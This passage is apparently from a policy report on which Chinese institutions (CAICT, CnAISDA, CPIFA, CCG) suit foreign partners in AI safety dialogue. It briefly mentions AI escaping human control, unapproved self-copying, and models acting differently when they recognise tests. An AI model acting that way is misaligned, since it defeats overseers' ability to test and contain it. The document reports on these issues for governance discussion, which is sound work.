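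The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is closer to that practical work. CAICT, an institute of the industry ministry, tests AI systems and helps write technical standards. At Concordia AI's 2024 forum, Wei described CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests covering social ethics and red lines for AI. In 2026 CAICT opened a new batch of safety assessments and invited Chinese companies to register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

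Talks with CAICT can therefore lead to technical tests and proposed standards, which a think tank can't offer. Suppose foreign and Chinese experts agree that a model should not help a user make a dangerous chemical. A think tank can publish that principle, but CAICT's engineers can write questions that test for it, run them on models that companies submit, and propose the method as a standard. The ministry can then use the results when it makes policy. CAICT's staff do much of the technical work that a rule requires, although CAICT is not the regulator.

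CAICT also works with foreigners on standards. On 15 May 2026 Wei chaired a meeting in Beijing on international standards for responsible AI, as part of a programme he leads with John Higgins of the International Association for AI Governance. The participants included the British Standards Institution and the Chinese companies Baidu, Lenovo and SenseTime, according to the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, which convened the meeting. They talked mostly about open-source AI and did not announce a standard. CAICT has also been involved in safety commitments by Chinese AI companies, though a limited search found no account of how anyone checks whether the companies keep them.

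CAICT is also a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in public in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, studied how it came about. Britain and the United States had created new government institutes to test frontier models. Chinese experts instead joined existing organisations together in a network, which meant the government did not have to choose one of them as the winner. The members include:

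- Tsinghua and Peking universities, and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai
- CAICT and another research centre under the industry ministry

The association is centred on Tsinghua and uses the university's address and telephone number. Fu Ying does not appear on its website but seems to be closely connected to it. The association mainly represents China in international discussions, including with foreign AI safety institutes, and also advises the government. According to Singer and colleagues, its leaders have credibly claimed official support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. When they wrote, the association did not test models itself, so a foreign institute that wants to compare test results would do better to approach a member such as CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Beijing Academy of Artificial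 Intelligence.

CAICT's main limit as a partner is that foreigners can't always tell what its tests measure. Singer and colleagues found that evaluations by CnAISDA's members ranged from dangerous chemistry to outputs that the government considers harmful to China's image, and that the quality of the evaluations was sometimes unclear. A high score could therefore mean that a model refuses to help with weapons, that it avoids political topics, or both. A foreign laboratory would need to see the questions and the scoring method before relying on a result.

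CAICT's priorities may also differ from those of foreign safety researchers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. The think tank was probably CAICT, which published a report on AI safety in November 2025. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Foreigners may therefore find it easier to begin with cyber misuse, which CAICT's engineers can already test for.

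### CPIFA

The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) can offer more senior participants. Its president, Wang Chao, led the Chinese side at the second meeting of an AI dialogue with Americans, held by video on 7 August 2024, and Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, took part. Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, led the American side, according to CPIFA's notice of the meeting (2024).

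The same four people took part in the third meeting, on 28 February 2025, again by video. The Chinese delegation also included Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, and Liang Zhixiang, a senior vice president of Baidu. Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences attended as AI governance experts. Both had spoken at Concordia AI's 2024 forum and helped to build CnAISDA, so a foreigner might meet them through several organisations. CPIFA's advantage is that it brought them together with former senior officials and a company executive, in a discussion chaired by a body close to the foreign ministry.

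That would suit an American group with a message for senior people in Beijing. Cui and Jiang know how the government works from the inside, and CPIFA could presumably report what it heard to the foreign ministry. The benefit may be smaller now that economic officials appear to be running the government dialogue on AI.

CPIFA has published little about what the talks achieved. The topic in February 2025 was current risks in AI governance and recommendations for dealing with them. CPIFA's notice of the third meeting (2025) reports that both sides considered the subject important and were willing to keep talking, but does not list the recommendations. Searches in English and Chinese found no record of a fourth meeting. The group may have continued in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether it still meets, which is its main limitation for a new partner.

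## Where foreign counterparts differ about CCG

Foreigners have argued about CCG since at least 2018, mostly over Wang Huiyao's ties to the Chinese Communist Party. They have written much less about CCG's influence in Beijing or its knowledge of AI, so the best evidence of their views on those questions is often whom they choose to work with or recommend. That evidence is weak, because an expert can leave CCG off a list without having formed any view of it.

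### Ties to the United Front

The United Front is the party's effort to win influence among people and groups outside its ranks, in China and abroad. The party's United Front Work Department leads it. In 2018 Wang's Chinese-language biography described him as a member of the department's expert advisory group and a vice-president of the Western Returned Scholars Association (WRSA), a body under the same department for Chinese people who have studied abroad. *Liu He Coming to DC; Kim Flies to Dalian to Meet Xi*, an issue of Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, quoted this biography next to an excerpt from the English one. The excerpt mentioned the association but not the advisory group.

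The advisory post caused a dispute in Washington that May. The Wilson Center, a research institution founded by Congress, had invited Wang to speak on a panel about Chinese political influence. Its notice described him only as CCG's founder and president. Marco Rubio, then a senator and later Secretary of State, asked the center to disclose Wang's link to the department. The center replied that it knew of the link and would disclose it at the event. By the day before the panel, Sinocism noted, Wang was no longer listed. He met other American think tanks on the same trip and visited the Wilson Center the following year.

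Robert Daly, who ran the center's China institute, defended the invitation in Foreign Policy magazine. He said people needed to know the Chinese government's views to respond to them. This defence treated Wang as a guide to official thinking, and so accepted much of the critics' case. The newsletter's writer also thought Wang should speak, provided that hosts disclosed his affiliations and let the audience decide, so neither defence relied on CCG being independent.

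The panel went ahead without Wang. One speaker, Kaiser Kuo of the media company The China Project, argued that Beijing's attempts to influence American opinion were clumsy, mostly defensive and largely ineffective. He thought a free press and disclosure laws could cope with them, while an overreaction could lead to racial profiling of Chinese scientists. His notes, published in *Much ado about the United Front* (Goldkorn, 2018), discuss influence work in general and don't mention CCG. If Kuo is right, a foreigner risks little by attending a CCG event, but might still worry about who would hear of a tentative proposal made there in private.

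In a 2025 interview with The Wire China, Wang first called the United Front association unsubstantiated. When the interviewer pointed to an archived page of CCG's website, Wang confirmed that he had been an expert adviser to the department for three or four years, and said he had advised it on helping returning students. He described the WRSA as a prestigious body, older than the party, that helps returnees settle, start businesses and find spouses. He said he no longer held any post in it or advised any United Front organisation, and was not a party member. Wang and his critics therefore agree on most of the facts about his posts but disagree about their significance.

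Foreign counterparts do not agree on how CCG began. USC U.S.-China Institute's *Western Returned Scholars Association delegation visits USCI*, a notice about a visit to California, states that the association created CCG. In 2023, CCG denied that the association had founded, run or financed it. CCG said it had once wrongly named the association as an initiator because a private think tank in China needed a link to an established body to survive. This explanation is plausible, but it means CCG once published an account of its origins that it now calls incorrect.

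Grünberg and Stec (2024) took a middle position in their MERICS study, *Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises*. They classed CCG as private and without official government affiliation, but thought it was probably closer to the party and state than it admits. They said they had no direct confirmation of this, and they still considered CCG useful for opening channels.

The rules for private Chinese think tanks matter more than any single post Wang has held. A private think tank must register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs. A government unit or an official federation of social scientists then acts as its sponsor and reviews its staffing, seminars, foreign exchanges and political work. A think tank that loses its sponsor can lose its registration. A foreign partner could reasonably ask CCG which body supervises it and whether that body sees records of private meetings.

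Wang told The Wire China that CCG airs all its events uncensored and that the government doesn't forbid it to do anything. CCG is evidently willing to host some criticism, but it cannot always keep it public. Grünberg and Stec report that Chinese scholars at a CCG seminar in October 2023 voiced frustration with needing approval to meet foreigners and with the pressure to promote official messages. But after scholars criticised China's propaganda abroad at a 2021 event, posts about the event began to disappear from Chinese social media.

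The European Union's decision to fund exchanges with CCG suggests that EU officials found the risks acceptable for that purpose. The EU's ambassador to China, Jorge Toledo Albiñana, calls the project "a valued platform" in his foreword to di Carlo. The project also includes the think tank of China's foreign ministry, so independence can't have been a condition for taking part, and the funding doesn't show that the EU considers CCG independent.

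The American news company Semafor made a similar choice in 2023, when it launched a business initiative with CCG and put Wang on its Chinese advisory board. Fox News drew attention to his United Front ties. Semafor's chief executive, Justin Smith, had written that the company did not believe local groups operated independently of the party. Semafor said it would pay CCG to handle local administration and would take no money from its Chinese partners.

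CCG's defenders can add that every Chinese partner has ties to the state. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by the recent graduate Yaqi Li, raises this problem with CAICT and the China AI Safety and Development Association. Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or a message from the state, and the answer affects which joint projects they can take on. The defence is fair, but foreigners have more trouble judging how much to allow for CCG's ties. CAICT is known to belong to a ministry, while CCG presents itself as independent and its ties remain unclear.

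### Reach into policy

Closeness to the state would benefit a foreign partner in one way, by helping CCG get ideas to officials. CCG claims that the authorities regularly consider its recommendations, which is easiest to believe on migration and skilled workers. Wang's 2018 biography says he had led an expert group on international talent strategy for the party's Organisation Department, which manages senior appointments. He had also been an expert in the group that drafted a national plan for developing talent.

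Wang and Miao Lu later argued for easier residence rules for foreigners. In 2020 the Ministry of Justice published draft rules with new routes to permanent residence, and nationalists attacked Wang for supporting them. The ministry may have taken the idea from elsewhere, but Wang had worked on the subject with official bodies for years.

A search found no comparable case on AI. Wang's call for an "AI Global Council" in February 2026 resembles China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. But Xi had promoted that plan at the APEC summit three months earlier, according to Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Wang was probably echoing official policy rather than shaping it.

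CCG's private status also puts it at a disadvantage. Grünberg and Stec divide Chinese think tanks into official ones inside the party and government, semi-official ones attached to bodies such as universities, and private ones such as CCG. They judge that private think tanks have the least direct effect on policy and may struggle to get data. The government has named 29 "national high-end think tanks", whose work can go to the top leadership. All 29 are official bodies, public universities, or institutes attached to official bodies or public universities.

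Chinese leaders respond to some reports with written comments, known as *pishi*, which they can use to request further research from official and semi-official think tanks. Hu Angang, a Tsinghua scholar, has explained World Bank and United Nations reports to the leadership, and Li Keqiang, then premier, reportedly endorsed some of his work in *pishi*. As a Tsinghua centre, CISS fits this system better than CCG does, though that doesn't prove that leaders read its work on AI.

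CCG may be more useful to officials as a source of information about foreigners. According to Grünberg and Stec, it can explain a Chinese position or test foreign reactions to an idea without committing the government, and it often gets privileged access to European officials. Officials in Beijing therefore have a reason to listen to CCG's account of a meeting. They would learn what foreigners think about an AI proposal, but that doesn't mean they would adopt it.

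Wang's access to officials has probably changed. He is no longer a State Council counsellor and says he has left his other advisory posts connected with the United Front. This strengthens his claim to independence but leaves him with fewer formal channels.

On AI, even good access to one ministry would not go far. The Asia Society argues that China's foreign and commerce ministries can take part in talks but cannot direct the military, the security services or the industrial planners. It considers other people more important, including:

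- Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who helps oversee the internet regulator and national security
- Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier responsible for science and technology policy
- He Lifeng, the vice premier who runs the trade talks with the United States

The former commerce officials in CCG's circle are closest to He's work. But the state planning commission can intervene in cases involving strategic technology, so a proposal would still need support elsewhere.

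### Expertise in AI

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS wrote the European paper that accompanies CCG's in di Carlo and recommends rather different people for talks on frontier AI. She thinks a major agreement between the EU and Chinese governments is unachievable, and that exchanges between experts are the most workable alternative. She wants the EU to support contacts between AI scientists and people who work on regulation and technical standards. She also thinks the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, should study advanced Chinese models and talk to companies such as DeepSeek.

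DeepSeek's R1 model is an example of why she would go to the companies. After its release in early 2025, testers found that it was easy to manipulate and handled sensitive data insecurely. Yet R1 fell below the AI law's size threshold for models that pose "systemic risk". A regulator dealing with such a case needs to know how the developer trained and tested the model, which DeepSeek's engineers could explain but CCG's trade and foreign policy specialists could not.

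Arcesati does not propose CCG as a partner, but she doesn't propose CISS, Concordia AI or CAICT by name either, so the omission doesn't imply a judgment of CCG. Her examples include a dialogue between Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading Chinese and Western scientists meet. At a session in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five red lines for AI, including one against systems copying themselves without human approval. CCG has published nothing on AI that is as specific about dangerous capabilities.

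Arcesati takes the risks of technical talks seriously. Joint work on testing could give one country dual-use technology or reveal weaknesses in the other's systems, so she suggests narrow subjects, such as emergency preparedness and funding for verification research. A general discussion at CCG would reveal less but would also be less likely to produce a testing method or an emergency plan.

Two overviews of US–China cooperation on AI also omit CCG. The China Focus essay describes a research network that includes the Brookings dialogue with CISS, the scientists' meetings and Concordia AI. The Asia Society's analysis covers the Chinese ministries and technical bodies that matter for government talks, and calls Concordia AI the "most active Track 2 connector" between Chinese and American safety specialists. The Asia Society's analysis deserves more weight because it examines in detail how the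 governments work, while the China Focus essay was a runner-up in a student-oriented contest. Neither ranks Chinese organisations as partners, and a search found no outside ranking that does. The most likely reason for the omission is that both focus on AI safety specialists and do not treat CCG as a source of them.

Some people in the field think it already has too many generalists. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) wrote that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with few scientists or people from industry. They feared that such groups would concentrate on geopolitics and neglect the technology. They thought scientists could work on safety tests and other shared problems with less political argument, and suggested joint research on biased algorithms and deepfakes.

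Sun works at CISS, so this was partly a criticism of institutions like his own. It applies at least as strongly to CCG, whose forums are full of ambassadors and former trade officials. CCG can bring in specialists, as it did with the three Americans who spoke about loss of control in April 2026, but this doesn't give the hosts the knowledge to question them closely or follow up afterwards.

The Asia Society also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know most about testing frontier models usually aren't the people who can make decisions. It says the Geneva talks ended mainly because the diplomats and White House officials who led them lacked both technical capacity and authority over frontier models. CCG has neither testing skills nor official authority, so on this analysis its best contribution would be to introduce technical experts to decision-makers.

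### Unofficial talks after the governments' agreement

At a Brookings event on 6 October 2026, two weeks after Xi's state visit, specialists discussed what the new government dialogue should do first. Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed that an official channel had "buy-in from Beijing", and said even a limited dialogue mattered if China's leaders had approved it. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes him at length but not on CCG or any other unofficial partner.

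A foreign foundation could take Chan's remarks as a reason to spend less on unofficial meetings, but they also support the opposite conclusion. If Chinese experts need political permission to talk about AI, allowing officials to talk may also make it easier for the experts to meet foreigners. Arcesati expects something similar in Europe, where she says many people treat contact with China on AI as taboo and experts need a signal of political support.

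Matt Sheehan argued for technical exchanges without binding commitments, much as he had at Concordia AI's 2024 forum. He mentioned ways to evaluate loss of control, and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asked how developers could build sandboxes (closed test environments) that would contain such models. A laboratory, CAICT or Concordia AI's expert contacts would be better placed to discuss these questions than CCG, which would struggle to add much.

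A generalist organisation such as CCG could contribute more to other parts of the discussion. Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would start by sharing limited information about AI incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now because he thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the necessary data. He preferred to work on standards, principles and guidelines. CCG could host a discussion of a public incident or a broad principle, although CISS has already held more detailed meetings on both.

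There is a stronger case for keeping unofficial channels open than for any particular host. Xu and Sun argued after Geneva that official talks made Track II more useful, because Track II could bring scientists and companies into the process. The Brookings dialogue with CISS then continued through the long gap in government talks, and the China Focus essay credits private funding for this. The essay also doubts that the Trump administration would agree to any bilateral framework on AI, which events in September 2026 proved wrong. But the new dialogue could lapse as the old one did.

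Grünberg and Stec found that CCG remained visible in Brussels throughout the Covid-19 pandemic, with online and in-person exchanges, when many visits by Chinese scholars had stopped. Those exchanges covered EU–China relations in general, but they suggest that if CCG established a regular dialogue on AI, it could keep it going through a bad period.

The Asia Society expects the governments to need at least one to two years to build a working process. During that time, it wants American officials to seek out China's safety specialists, especially those at institutions in the safety association. It argues that these specialists may be the best source of trust and technical help for the official talks, but that American officials have not engaged with them seriously. A foundation that followed this advice would probably start with Concordia AI or the association's members, and turn to CCG only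 to reach a wider audience.

CCG's wider audience could matter to countries other than the United States and China. The China Focus essay argues that governments in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America need help to govern AI, and that American and Chinese experts could provide it together. Few of those governments take part in the US–China dialogue, but many will have to regulate models that American and Chinese companies build. CCG could ask its foreign guests what their countries need from an incident warning or a safety test, and pass their answers to the specialists.
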